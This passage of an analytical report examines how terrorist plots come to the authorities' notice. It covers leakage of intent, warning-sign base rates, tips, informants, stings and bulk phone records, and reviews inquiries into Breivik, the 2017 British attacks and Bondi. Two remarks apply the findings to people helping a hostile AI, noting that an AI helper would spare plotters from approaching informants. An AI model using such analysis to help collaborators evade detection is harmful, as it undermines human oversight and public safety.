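The last column has too few pairs and trios to mean much. In the top row, one rate is two and a half times the other, but differences between the samples could account for much of the gap. Ellis and colleagues relied on public sources, and they acknowledge that these often omit plots that the authorities disrupted early or the plotters abandoned. Public sources nearly always include attacks, so the launched share comes out too high. Kenyon and colleagues started from court convictions, which include plotters whom the police arrested early and exclude attackers who died, so their share probably comes out too low. A fair estimate for lone actors is likely to lie between 30% and 76%, which is too wide a range to be much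 use to police.

The choice of weapon can also reverse a comparison. In the data of Ellis and colleagues, all the identified firearms plots and 92% of the plots with knives or other blades became attacks, but only 45% of the plots with explosives did. Buying chemicals and testing a device takes time and gives the police more chances. Now suppose that 70 of 100 lone plotters choose a gun or a knife and 30 choose a bomb, while 100 groups do the reverse. If 95% of gun and knife plots and 45% of bomb plots become attacks, whoever is behind them, the launched share for lone plotters is

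$$0.70 \times 95 + 0.30 \times 45 = 80\%$$

and for groups it is

$$0.30 \times 95 + 0.70 \times 45 = 60\%.$$

Across all the plots, lone actors are harder to stop, but among bomb plots alone there is no difference. The 100% for firearms is probably too high, because a plot does not count as a firearms plot if the police arrest the plotter before he has chosen a weapon.

Researchers also define success differently, as the gap between weapon use and goals reached in the American data shows. Ellis and colleagues call a launched attack successful, but 76% of the plots they studied killed nobody and 58% injured nobody. A study that counted only deadly attacks as successes would therefore give a very different picture of how effective lone actors are.

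The comparison also depends on how researchers classify a person whose only accomplice is an undercover officer. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) studied American supporters of Islamic State and excluded three people who believed they were under the group's command but were dealing with FBI agents. Another researcher might count such people as lone actors because they had no real accomplice, which would add foiled plots to the lone actors' record. Given how often the FBI uses stings, this choice alone could determine whether lone actors or groups appear to be detected more often.

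How simple an attack is seems to matter more to whether it is stopped than whether the attacker works alone. The evidence does not support the claim that lone actors are the hardest to stop simply because they are alone. Two friends with kitchen knives are probably harder to stop than one man who spends three months building a bomb. If the same holds for people who would help a hostile AI, the complexity of the task would be a better guide to the authorities' chances of stopping them than whether they work alone.

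### What lone plotters tell other people

A lone plotter has no accomplices who could betray him, but he may still talk about his plans. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that their attacks were rarely sudden and that other people generally knew something beforehand. The sample includes isolated pairs and some people trained or equipped by a group, so not all of them acted strictly alone. Several later studies also measured what others knew beforehand, using different samples and questions.

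| Study | Sample | What others knew or heard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | 119 people who attacked or planned to | The person's extremist ideology | 79% |
| Gill and colleagues | The same | Family or friends knew of a specific intent to commit terrorism | 64% |
| Gill and colleagues | The same | Details of the preparation | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 55 lone actors | Radical or extremist convictions | 86% |
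| Ellis and colleagues | 120 people in Europe | Extreme views or intent | 46% |
| FBI | 52 attackers in the United States | Research, planning or preparation | 25% |

The figures from Schuurman and colleagues add less independent support for Gill's than they seem to. The researchers took 43 of their 55 cases from Gill and colleagues, choosing those with the richest information about planning. Plotters who told nobody leave little evidence, so this method favours people who talked. The study is more useful for its detail, which for five Dutch cases included police files and interviews with investigators or prosecutors. Schuurman and colleagues found that most lone actors were bad at keeping secrets and gave themselves away months or even years before the attack. Rose and Morrison, who report the 86% figure, point out that other signs of preparation often appeared only after the plotter had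 started to talk. If that is typical, a friend or relative may have the earliest chance to notice.

The European figure of 46% is lower, and much of the leakage it counts was vague. In 35% of the cases with leakage, the person revealed only his ideology, for example by expressing extreme views to friends. In 44% he gave some indication that he intended to act, and in 21% he shared details of the attack. About 30% of all the European perpetrators therefore revealed an intention to act, and about 10% revealed details. Gill and colleagues found 64% for intent and 58% for details of preparation. The European researchers acknowledge that their database lists many entries as "unknown", which would lower their figures.

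Who hears a leak matters as much as how often attackers leak. RUSI (2016), a policy paper from a London defence institute that draws on the same European database, reports that religiously inspired lone actors directed 45% of their leakage to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing ones. A campaign that asks families to come forward would therefore probably work better against jihadists than against right-wing attackers. Rose and Morrison used court records to study what 31 people convicted in the United States had leaked. They mostly expressed general support for violence in public posts online, and were more likely to reveal their intentions and the details of a plot aloud, to people they took for fellow supporters. The leaks that strangers can see therefore tend to be less informative. This seems at odds with the English study, in which lone attackers were more likely than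 others to signal their intent online. The American sample is small, and the two teams may have drawn the line between support and intent differently.

The lowest figure comes from an FBI review of 52 lone attacks between 1972 and 2015. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that 33 of the attacks were fatal and that they killed 258 people. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019), 96% of the attackers produced writing or videos for others to see, but someone else became aware of the research, planning or preparation in only 25% of cases. The 96% figure is weak evidence of advance warning, because an attacker can write a manifesto for the public and release it on the day of the attack.

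The difference between 25% and Gill's 58% may arise because the FBI studied only people who attacked, whereas Gill and colleagues also included people who planned attacks but did not carry them out. A plotter who is stopped because he told a friend, who called the police, is not in the FBI's sample. If 58 of 100 lone plotters tell someone about their preparations, and the police stop 44 of those 58 (about three quarters) but none of the 42 who tell nobody, then 14 of the 56 who attack, or 25%, will have told someone. These numbers are only illustrative, since the researchers' coding rules may differ and Gill's own sample contains many successful attackers. But the example shows why a low leakage rate among attackers can be a sign that leaks are useful to the police.

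### The same signs in people who never attack

All these studies begin with terrorists and look backwards. Once a man has attacked, police and journalists go through his messages and interview people he knew, and the remarks they find look like warnings. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) applied an 18-item checklist of warning signs to the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, and found 72% of the signs. This is a useful account of one case, but it doesn't show how many men with the same signs never attacked, because nobody searches their pasts with the same care.

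*The Base Rate Study* estimates how common such signs are in the general population. Of 2,108 people surveyed, 22.6% said they were aware of someone else's extremist ideology, and 7.8% said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. At that rate, nearly four million people in a country with 50 million adults would report witnessing such a threat. Some of them would have heard the same person, and some would probably be using the words loosely. About 4% of the respondents apparently said that the extremist they knew had committed an act of extremist violence, which is far too many under any strict definition. Even if the true figure for threats were a hundredth of the reported one, the police would still have tens of thousands of reports to follow up.

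Comparisons between attackers and similar people who did not attack avoid part of the hindsight problem, and they show that the warning signs help distinguish the two groups. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes a comparison of 58 "sovereign citizens", Americans who reject the government's authority. Thirty had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 only nonviolent crimes. Leakage was more common in the violent group, and the total score on the 18-item checklist classified 75.9% of the 58 people correctly. Another comparison, of 33 attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had successfully managed as security concerns, found significant differences on half of the 18 signs.

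But about half the people in these samples are attackers, a far higher share than in the real world. If one in a thousand people who sympathize with a terrorist cause will act on it, as McCauley and Moskalenko estimate, then a group of 10,000 sympathizers includes ten future attackers. If the checklist is right about 76% of the time for attackers and non-attackers alike, it will flag about eight of the ten, along with about 2,400 people who would never have hurt anyone. Only about one in 300 of the people it flags would be a real attacker, and a service that put all of them under surveillance would quickly run out of officers.

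Adding personal characteristics doesn't solve this. Nottingham Trent University reports that 57% of the English and Welsh lone attackers had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a personality disorder, compared with 10% of the group members. This helps to tell lone attackers from group attackers, but police need to tell them from the millions of other people with such conditions, almost none of whom plan attacks. The attackers in the FBI study were all men, but they had no other characteristic in common. John Wyman, who headed the centre that did the research, told the news agency UPI (2019) that "there's no checklist or scoresheet" that can show whether someone is a threat. The Department of Justice summary of the study offers more hope for prevention than for prediction, because the authorities may be able to stop some attacks if people recognize and report worrying behaviour early.

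Schuurman and colleagues suggest looking for intent and capability together. Many people make threats, but far fewer also start to acquire weapons or practise with them, so the combination should produce fewer false alarms, though the researchers don't claim it would eliminate them. How much it helps depends on how unusual the preparations are. Buying bomb ingredients after threatening a politician stands out in any country, but buying a rifle stands out much less in the United States, where the purchase is usually legal, than in Britain. Even in Europe, lone attackers legally owned 38% of the firearms they used, according to Ellis and colleagues. Jensen and colleagues warn that the most common signs of a mass-casualty plot in their data (a threat, online research and the purchase of a gun) may not be visible to the police or alarm them. A man who plans to use a knife may already own one,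 in which case his threat is the only sign.

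## How foiled plots came to notice

If a threat is the only sign of a plot, the police depend on whoever hears it to report it. Jensen and colleagues recorded the first lead for most of the foiled plots in their American data. The table gives their percentages for mass-casualty plots, which total slightly less than 100%.

| Initial lead | Share of foiled mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|
| Tip from a member of the community | 33.0% |
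| Informant or undercover officer | 24.8% |
| Separate criminal investigation | 13.7% |
| Social media | 9.9% |
| Tip from family or a friend | 9.6% |
| Someone inside the group | 4.3% |
| Surveillance | 1.9% |
| Tip from a bank | 0.2% |

Nearly half of these plots came to light because somebody volunteered information, usually a bystander who had seen something suspicious or overheard a worrying remark. The share was similar for low-casualty plots, where bystanders supplied the initial lead in 32.4% of cases and family or friends in 16.7%.

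A plot rarely first comes to notice because one plotter turns in another. If groups are easier to find than people acting alone, it is probably mainly because outsiders overhear them or they try to recruit someone who works for the police. Surveillance can still be useful despite its low figure. Officers need a reason to follow a person or tap his phone, so surveillance usually starts after someone else has supplied a name.

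The few property crimes that the authorities foiled came to notice differently. Informants or undercover officers supplied the first lead in 42.4% of them and separate investigations in 27.3%, but these percentages imply a total of only about 33 plots.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 that aimed to cause casualties or wreck critical infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 of them. The first clue to these 68 came from federal police in 20 cases, the public in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence work in 13.

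In 12 of the 68 cases, a member of the public reported a specific plot. In another 12, the plotter asked an informant or undercover officer for help. Someone who could get the same help from an AI would have less need to approach a stranger, so such leads might be rarer among people who helped a hostile AI. Police discovered 12 more plots while investigating crimes with no known link to terrorism. In half of these cases, the crime, such as robbery or counterfeiting, turned out to be part of the preparations. The other half involved unrelated matters such as traffic stops and parole violations.

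Only one case began with a report of someone who seemed to be scouting a target, which surprised the researchers because this behaviour gets so much official attention. None began with a report of stockpiled weapons or materials, although police often found stockpiles once they had another reason to search. Strom and colleagues also found more than 135 small attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled, and left them out of the 86.

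### Precise information and connected dots

Dahl thinks the authorities foil plots when they get very precise information about what a particular group is planning, mostly from ordinary domestic police work and informants. He thinks most plots don't fit the lesson that official reviews drew from the attacks of September 11, 2001, which was that the government had held much of the information it needed but failed to put it together.

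His evidence is the 128 plots in his collection that the authorities or other outsiders stopped before an attempt. He separated plots inside the United States from those abroad and recorded every factor that helped stop each one, so a plot can count under more than one factor.

| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 66 | 14 |
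| Signals intelligence (phone taps, internet monitoring) | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounter with police or border officers | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Plotters' own public threats | 5 | 0 |

Dahl uses "human intelligence" to mean informants, undercover officers and tips from the public, and found that it contributed to 74% of the domestic cases. In the data of Jensen and colleagues, the same sources supplied the initial lead in about 72% of foiled mass-casualty plots. The two figures are close partly by chance, since Dahl counted any contribution, not just the initial lead.

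Some of the chance encounters were especially lucky. In December 1999 a customs officer at Port Angeles, Washington, became suspicious of Ahmed Ressam, the would-be "Millennium bomber", as he entered from Canada. In 1995 men planning to blow up a dozen airliners over the Pacific started a fire in their Manila flat, which brought the Philippine authorities there.

Strom and colleagues also looked at what persuaded the authorities to open a full investigation. In 31 of the 68 foiled plots the first clue was enough, and in 34 the police had to follow it up with a search, surveillance or an interrogation. Links between separate investigations or intelligence files prompted the full investigation in only three. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that their public sources probably understate the value of such links, and they do not argue against investing in methods for finding them.

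Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011) credited the Bush administration's policies on information sharing and intelligence gathering, which Dahl thinks matter less, with foiling nearly all the plots listed in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, their report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Strom and colleagues used that list as one of their sources, so the two teams disagree mainly about how to describe many of the same cases. For example, if the FBI recruits an informant in a mosque, one can call this intelligence gathering or old-fashioned police work.

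Dahl's collection has no successful attacks, so he can't say whether tips and informants were just as common in plots that succeeded. Strom and colleagues included successful plots, and found clues that might have exposed 7 of the 18 that attackers carried out. In three of these seven, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. Evidently, a plot can stay hidden despite a clue if the person who receives it doesn't act on it.

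### Bulk telephone records

The largest recent attempt to find plotters without waiting for a tip was a secret American program that collected telephone records. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) described the program to a committee of Congress. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that had studied the program with access to classified documents. Some telephone companies had to give the National Security Agency (NSA) nearly all their call records every day. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

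Analysts could not browse the records freely. They began with a "seed", a number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. They could then look up every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and so on up to three steps. If each number had contact with 50 others and there was no overlap, a single seed would lead to

$$50 + 50^2 + 50^3 = 127{,}550$$

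numbers. The method casts a wide net around a known suspect, but a plotter who has never called anyone near a suspect is outside it.

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting telephone records in bulk. Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by saying that it had helped to avert more than 50 threats. New America, a Washington think tank, checked that claim against 225 people whom the United States had linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology and charged with terrorism. Its report, *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, concludes that the bulk telephone records helped to start at most four of the cases (1.8%), and that all NSA surveillance helped to start 17 (7.5%).

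The researchers could not find out how the investigations of another 62 people began. The NSA's share stays at 7.5% if it started none of those cases and rises to 35% if it started all of them. Neither extreme is likely. An informant took part in 23 of the 62 cases.

Even the government's best example was weak. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia. He was raising money and had no plot in the United States. The telephone records program linked him to a Somali number. The program was meant to save time, but it saved none in this case because the FBI waited two months before tapping his phone.

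*A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report* (Wittes, 2014) argues that Americans facing criminal charges are a poor sample of the NSA's work, because the agency mainly watches foreigners abroad. Wittes adds that its best results may never reach an American court, and that prosecutors try to keep its role out of the cases that do. Information can also be vital to a case it did not start. After the Boston Marathon bombing, for example, investigators would have wanted to know at once whether the bombers had contacts overseas. Wittes also notes that 24 of the 105 incidents in the sample took place before 2006, when a court first approved the program in its later form.

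These are good objections to the figure for all NSA surveillance, but they are weaker against the figure for telephone records, because that program was meant specifically to find suspects inside the United States. The Oversight Board had also seen the secret evidence that New America lacked. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that the board found no case involving a threat to the country in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members endorsed the board's conclusions and two disagreed. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

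### How much a tip or an informant helps

Jensen and colleagues tried to measure the effect of tips and informants directly. In their regression on violent plots, the odds that plotters used a weapon were 93% lower if there was an informant and 92% lower if a bystander had tipped off the police. For a plotter who would otherwise have a 30% chance of using a weapon, either one reduces the chance to about 3%. The estimates are imprecise, and given the standard errors, the true reduction in the odds could be from 54% to 99% for informants and from 65% to 98% for tips.

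Even the low ends would be large effects, but the coding of the two variables exaggerates them. A plot counts as having a tip if a civilian reported it to the police, and as having an informant if an informant knew about it. In both cases the police almost certainly knew about the plot, which they must to foil it, while every plot that nobody noticed ends up in the comparison group.

An invented example shows how far this can distort the result. Suppose that 200 groups plot attacks. The police learn of 100 of these plots and stop 90. Nobody notices the other 100 groups, of which 60 carry out their attack and 40 botch it. Now suppose that the police place informants in 50 of the plots that they already know about, and that the informants make no difference whatever: officers stop 45 of the 50, the same rate as in the other known plots. The odds of an attack are then 5 to 45 with an informant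 and 65 to 85 without one, which gives an odds ratio of

$$\frac{5/45}{65/85} \approx 0.15.$$

The informants seem to have cut the odds by 85%, although they achieved nothing.

The real regression is better than this because it controls for tips when it estimates the effect of informants, but it has no variable for plots that the police discovered through social media or another investigation. Jensen and colleagues also count 316 foiled plots in which the police used informants or undercover officers, but their figures on initial leads imply that one of these supplied the first lead in only about 140. In the other plots, more than half of the total, the police seem to have known about the plot before the informant did.

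Fast plots add to the distortion. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016), in *American jihadi terrorism*, cite an estimate that jihadist plots in the United States last about nine months on average before an arrest or an attack, and that 95% of them last between 33 and 750 days. An informant needs time to win the plotters' trust. If a man buys a gun on Monday and attacks on Friday, an informant will almost never have been involved, and the attack will usually succeed. Comparing plots with and without informants therefore makes informants look more effective than they are.

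The regression supports the more modest claim that the police usually stop a violent plot if they know about it early enough. Neither the number of police officers per resident where the plotter lived nor his distance from an FBI office had a significant effect. Jensen and colleagues conclude that reports from bystanders matter more than the size of the police force. They may well be right, but a city could hire more officers because it has more crime, which would hide any benefit.

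### Stings

The dispute over stings is about what would have happened without them. The case of six men who plotted to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, raises most of the arguments. According to Dahl, it began in January 2006, when the men took a videotape to an electronics shop to have it copied to DVD. An employee saw men on the tape chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles, and reported it.

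The FBI hired an informant, Mahmoud Omar, who befriended the men by posing as an Egyptian with a military background and recorded more than 100 hours of conversation. It later placed a second informant in the group to check on Omar. The men scouted several bases and settled on Fort Dix, where one of them had delivered pizza. After about 15 months, the police arrested the group when two of them tried to buy assault rifles at Omar's flat. A jury convicted five of the men of conspiring to kill military personnel, and four of them received life sentences. The sixth man pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

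A defence lawyer can point out that the video showed men with guns but no plan, and that the plan took shape while a paid informant was among them. Both informants were also flawed witnesses. One reportedly had a criminal conviction, and the other had bragged about wanting to kill. A prosecutor can answer that the men were training with weapons before the FBI had heard of them, and that most people would not agree to murder soldiers because a new friend liked the idea. Without the informants, the men might have attacked a base, or they might have kept making videos for years without attacking anyone.

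Gruenewald and colleagues write that the authorities have thwarted plots mainly by arranging for informants and undercover agents to meet people they suspect of radicalizing. They also report the objection of civil rights groups that the police may largely have manufactured some of these plots. It therefore matters who approached whom. In the 12 cases in which Strom and colleagues found that the plotter had asked an informant or officer for help, he at least wanted help before anyone offered it. But it can be hard to establish who made the first approach. Dahl writes that four men in Newburgh, New York, who planned to attack a synagogue, apparently came to notice when they tried to recruit an informant. In 2023 the judge who had sentenced them ordered the release of three of them and wrote that the FBI had invented the conspiracy.

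Juries in American terrorism trials have generally rejected the defence of entrapment. The legal test is whether the defendant was already inclined to commit the crime, whereas researchers want to know whether he could have carried it out without the sting. A man can be quite willing to set off a bomb and have no chance of getting one. The best reply to critics of stings is that he might one day meet somebody who could give him a real one. Stings also make everyone else in the movement suspicious of offers of help, which may be one reason why plotters who recruit others fail so often.

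The effect on the statistics can at least be bounded. From the outcome percentages of Jensen and colleagues, the authorities foiled about 583 of 1,201 plots, or 49%. If a quarter of the 316 plots with informants or undercover officers would never have existed without them, the foiled share becomes

$$\frac{583-79}{1201-79} \approx 45\%.$$

If none of the 316 plots would have existed without a sting, the figure falls to 30%. That assumption is absurd for the cases in which the police were following up a tip about a specific plan, but even the harshest view of stings leaves hundreds of foiled plots.

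These calculations leave out another drawback of stings. Of the 316 plots, 41.8% were jihadist, and critics argue that stings unfairly single out Muslims and other minorities. Strom and colleagues warn that ethnic or religious profiling damages trust among people close to radical movements, whose tips the police need. A sting that produces one conviction could therefore deprive the police of several future tips, though nobody seems to have measured this.

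### The Manchester gun plot

In a recent British case, much depended on a single undercover officer. In May 2024, counterterrorism police arrested Walid Saadaoui in a hotel car park in Bolton, where he had come to collect two assault rifles, a pistol and almost 200 rounds of ammunition. He and an accomplice, Amar Hussein, planned to use such weapons to kill Jews in and around Manchester. The officer, whom Saadaoui knew as Farouk, supplied the guns, which had been deactivated.

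Saadaoui had expressed support for Islamic State on Facebook under false names, and he met Farouk online and took him for a fellow supporter. He told Farouk that he wanted to attack Jews and asked him to help bring guns into the country. Saadaoui and Hussein went to Dover to see how smugglers might get weapons through the port, and they looked over Jewish neighbourhoods in north Manchester. In December 2025 a jury convicted both men of preparing acts of terrorism. It also convicted Saadaoui's brother, Bilel, of failing to tell the police about the plan.

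The police recognized the plot because Saadaoui described it to one of their own people. They controlled the delivery of the guns, so they could choose when to stop him. Most services are never in such a good position, and the police were in it because Saadaoui needed guns, which are very hard to get in Britain.

It is less clear what he would have done if he had never met Farouk. The intention and the choice of victims seem to have been his own, and he had a real accomplice, so the case is stronger than a sting in which the police supply everything. But the rifles came through the police. He might have found a criminal to sell him working ones, in which case the police were probably right to describe a potential massacre. He might also have given up on guns and used a knife or a car, as a man did outside a synagogue in Manchester in October 2025, in an attack in which two members of the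 congregation died. Such an attack needs no supplier, so an undercover officer has nothing to offer the attacker.

### Who reports, and what stops them

Bilel Saadaoui's silence fits a wider pattern. In Gill and colleagues' study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, family or friends knew of a specific intent in 64% of cases. Family and friends supplied the initial lead in only 9.6% of the foiled mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots. The samples differ, but the gap is so wide that many people close to a plotter must have known something and either said nothing or spoken up only after the police had heard from someone else.

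Surveys confirm that people hesitate to report those close to them. The polling firm ICM interviewed British Muslims for a Channel 4 documentary broadcast in 2016. About a third said they would contact the police if they thought someone close to them was getting involved with people who supported terrorism in Syria. The share was slightly lower in a comparison sample of the general public, so the reluctance seems to have had little to do with religion. The question was about associating with supporters of terrorism, and more people would presumably call the police about a bomb.

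Paul Thomas, Michele Grossman and colleagues interviewed people in British communities for *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2017), asking what they would do if a friend or relative became involved in violent extremism. Most said they would first try to talk to the person themselves, then turn to family or someone respected in the community, and go to the police only after that. Those who were willing to report mainly wanted to protect the person from harm. They were afraid of being wrong, of getting the person into worse trouble than he deserved, and of what others would think of them. Many wanted to talk face to face with someone local rather than ring a national hotline.

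Strangers hesitate to report suspicions too. The shop employee in the Fort Dix case first went home and told his family about the video. He wasn't sure that the threat was real, but he decided that "that's not my job or decision to make", as Dahl quotes him. The next day he told his managers and called the police. If he had waited until he was sure, the FBI might never have heard of the men. Others prefer to stay anonymous. In 2001 someone sent the FBI in Buffalo, New York, an unsigned, handwritten letter naming eight men who had supposedly attended an al-Qaeda camp. The FBI eventually arrested six men who had been there, but found no firm evidence that they were planning an attack.

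The letter was accurate about the camp and evidently came from somebody who knew the men. The case would not encourage someone to report a brother, because the men went to prison even though most of them appear to have turned away from violence. People are likely to report earlier if they expect a conversation with a local officer rather than an armed raid. The police can't promise the milder response in every case, because some of the people reported do turn out to have a bomb.

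### What more reports cost

Governments can get more reports by asking for them. In Britain, teachers, doctors and other public employees have a legal duty to help keep people from being drawn into terrorism, and they can refer anyone they are worried about to the government's Prevent program. The police assess each referral, and a local panel may offer support such as mentoring to people who seem at risk. Referrals have recently exceeded 10,000 in a year, compared with the about 7,000 that officials had expected.

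If the staff could handle only the expected number, they would have to give each referral 30% less time or leave at least 3,000 waiting at the end of the year. Either would make them more likely to overlook somebody dangerous. Discouraging the extra referrals would be reckless, since nobody knows in advance which ones matter. But if most of them concern people who pose no danger, the program can become worse at its job even as more of the public reports to it.

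Strom and colleagues found the same difficulty on a smaller scale among American police when they interviewed 20 officers and analysts about reports of suspicious activity. Every organization had its own reporting form. None regularly used a rating scheme to decide which reports were serious, so analysts relied on their own experience, and they found telephone tips especially hard to judge. They tended to pass on anything that might have a link to terrorism and let the FBI assess it. This protects the local analyst from blame, but it fills the federal databases with reports of little value. Local officers also complained that they rarely learned what became of their reports, so they had no way to tell which kinds were worth sending.

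## Inquiries into attacks that were not stopped

Analysts sometimes set aside reports about people who go on to attack. After a serious attack, governments often appoint a judge or a commission to find out who knew what. These inquiries can demand secret files and question the officers who handled them, which academic researchers can almost never do. Readers can use the findings to trace a piece of information from the person who noticed it to the person who decided it didn't matter.

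### Breivik and the customs list

Anders Breivik was never a subject of interest. On 22 July 2011 he set off a van bomb outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people, and then shot dead 69 more on the island of Utøya, most of them at a Labour Party youth camp. He had no serious criminal record, had bought his guns legally, and had posted comments about Islam online that resembled those of many other people.

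The authorities had one trace of Breivik's preparations. Norwegian customs took part in an international project to track chemicals that can be used in bombs, and in the winter before the attack it gave the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST) a list of several dozen people who had bought from a Polish dealer. Breivik was on the list for an order worth about 120 kroner, or $20. PST gave the list low priority and did not look into him.

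The 22 July Commission concluded in August 2012 that PST could have become aware of Breivik if it had worked better and looked more widely, but it found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have averted the attacks. An officer who looked him up in spring 2011 would have found a man with two licensed guns who was renting a farm, a description that fits many Norwegians.

The commission was much firmer about other failures. The government had decided years earlier to close the street outside its offices to traffic, but it was still open in 2011, and the commission judged that closing it could have prevented the bombing. About ten minutes after the explosion, a passer-by phoned the police to describe an armed man in uniform and gave them the registration number of his car. The message lay on a desk for some 20 minutes, and the commission concluded that the police could have stopped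 Breivik sooner. It is much harder to judge what PST would have made of a $20 order than what a barrier or a radio call would have done.

### The British attacks of 2017

MI5 had come across three of the six men who carried out the four attacks in Britain between March and June 2017. David Anderson, a barrister who had reviewed Britain's terrorism laws for the government, checked the internal reviews by MI5 and the police and published his assessment that December. Khalid Masood, who killed five people at Westminster, had been a subject of interest until MI5 closed his file in 2012. He had been a minor figure in investigations of other people, and MI5 had no sign that he was planning anything.

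Salman Abedi killed 22 people at a concert at the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017. MI5 first opened a file on him in 2014, when officers thought he might be a man they had seen with a suspect. He turned out to be someone else, and they closed the file that July. In October 2015 they reopened it because of a supposed contact with an Islamic State figure in Libya, and closed it the same day when they learned the contact was indirect.

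In the months before the attack, MI5 twice received intelligence about Abedi whose content is still secret. According to Anderson, MI5 thought at the time that it concerned either innocent activity or ordinary crime, but in retrospect it was highly relevant to the plot. He accepted that the decision not to reopen the file was understandable, though he thought the attack might conceivably have been averted "had the cards fallen differently".

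Sir John Saunders, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, went further in March 2023 after questioning MI5 officers in closed hearings. He found that MI5's official account did not match what its officers had thought at the time. One of them had seen a possible national security concern in one of the two pieces of intelligence, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up that day. Saunders thought MI5 missed a chance to act because of the delay. Officers might have stopped Abedi at the airport when he came back from Libya four days before the attack, or followed him to the car where he kept his explosives. Saunders saw a realistic possibility that prompt action would have produced intelligence that prevented the bombing, but he could not say that it would have.

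Khuram Butt, the leader of the three men who attacked London Bridge in June 2017, was under active investigation at the time. His brother-in-law had phoned the police's anti-terrorist hotline about him in 2015, but the information never reached the MI5 team on the case. MI5 also suspended the investigation twice because it needed the staff for more urgent work, the second time after the Westminster attack. But the coroner, Mark Lucraft, was not persuaded that the missed opportunities could realistically have saved lives. Butt's investigators believed he wanted to carry out an attack, but they had watched him for about two years without finding evidence that he was preparing one.

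### Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Police shot dead one of them, Sajid Akram, 50. His son Naveed, 24, faces 15 counts of murder. Much of the evidence is secret because a trial is pending.

The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, examined Naveed Akram for six months from October 2019 because of his links to other people under investigation, The Jewish Chronicle reports. Those people belonged to an Islamic State cell in Sydney, and Akram was not on a terrorism watchlist before the attack, according to Rubinsztein-Dunlop, Workman and Caisley (2025). The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in a *TV interview* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2025) that officers check everyone a suspect associates with, and that Akram had been one of those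 people and had shown no ideology at the time.

In its *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026), ASIO stood by its 2019 assessment that the Akrams neither held violent extremist views nor intended to act on any. A reviewer from outside the agency, with full access to its records, had re-examined the case. ASIO said it had not known that the two men were planning anything, and it believed they had hidden their plot carefully.

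If ASIO was right about Naveed Akram in 2019, the failure came later. Several events in the following years might have prompted a second look, but what the agencies knew about them is in dispute. According to Patrick's *Royal commission asks ASIO chief softball questions over Bondi massacre*, Sajid Akram applied for a hunting licence in 2020, received it in 2023, and then bought rifles and shotguns legally. Patrick also repeats a report that the pair may have tried to enter Afghanistan in late 2022 or early 2023. The Nightly's *Albanese Government dodges questions* describes allegations that the federal police and border officials knew of trips to extremist hotspots and did not tell ASIO or the state police. In *Director-General of Security*, a statement a week after the attack, the head of ASIO, Mike Burgess (2025), had already denied that his own agency failed to pass on relevant intelligence.

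There is also a dispute over which lists Naveed Akram was on. The socialist news site WSWS (2026) cites a press report that ASIO put him on a "known entity" list in 2021 or 2022, after its investigation had ended. It also repeats a claim by "Marcus", a former ASIO infiltrator, that he had told the agency both men supported Islamic State. WSWS is hostile to the security services, and Marcus's claim has not been tested in public. A person can be on a known entity list without being on a watchlist. A known entity list may only record that a file exists, whereas a watchlist is supposed to make an official act when the person's name comes up.

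The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, led by the former High Court judge Virginia Bell, has not yet said whether anyone could have prevented the attack. Its *Interim Report* (30 April 2026) makes 14 recommendations, five of them confidential. The first would extend the police procedures for the main Jewish holy days to other high-risk Jewish festivals, so Bell, like the Norwegian commission, recommended better protection before deciding whether the attack could have been detected. SBS News' *'Inevitable failures'* reports her view that gaps in the law had not held the agencies back, and that she could not judge their work from their own submissions alone. She then held closed hearings. The public hearings ended on 26 August 2026, after evidence from 348 witnesses, and the final report is due on 18 December, according to SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report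 later than planned* (2026).

One question for Bell is whether ASIO had enough people working on terrorism. In December, Burgess denied that the agency had "defunded and deprioritised" counterterrorism. The interim report found that ASIO's funding grew by 37% between 2020 and 2025, while the amount allocated to counterterrorism fell significantly. By May, Burgess had told the commission that the agency had been "stretched" (Arab News, *Australia spy agency 'stretched' before Bondi attack*, 2026).

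Patrick describes an exercise in which ASIO officers reviewed the files of extremists they had judged unlikely to turn violent. They covered only the last 12 months of files, which Burgess said was partly because of limited resources. The examination of Naveed Akram ended around April 2020, so unless officers had reopened his file, a 12-month review after about April 2021 would have missed him.

### Southport

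On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, killed three girls aged six, seven and nine at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to kill ten other people. He is serving at least 52 years in prison. The authorities had been dealing with him for almost five years before the attack.

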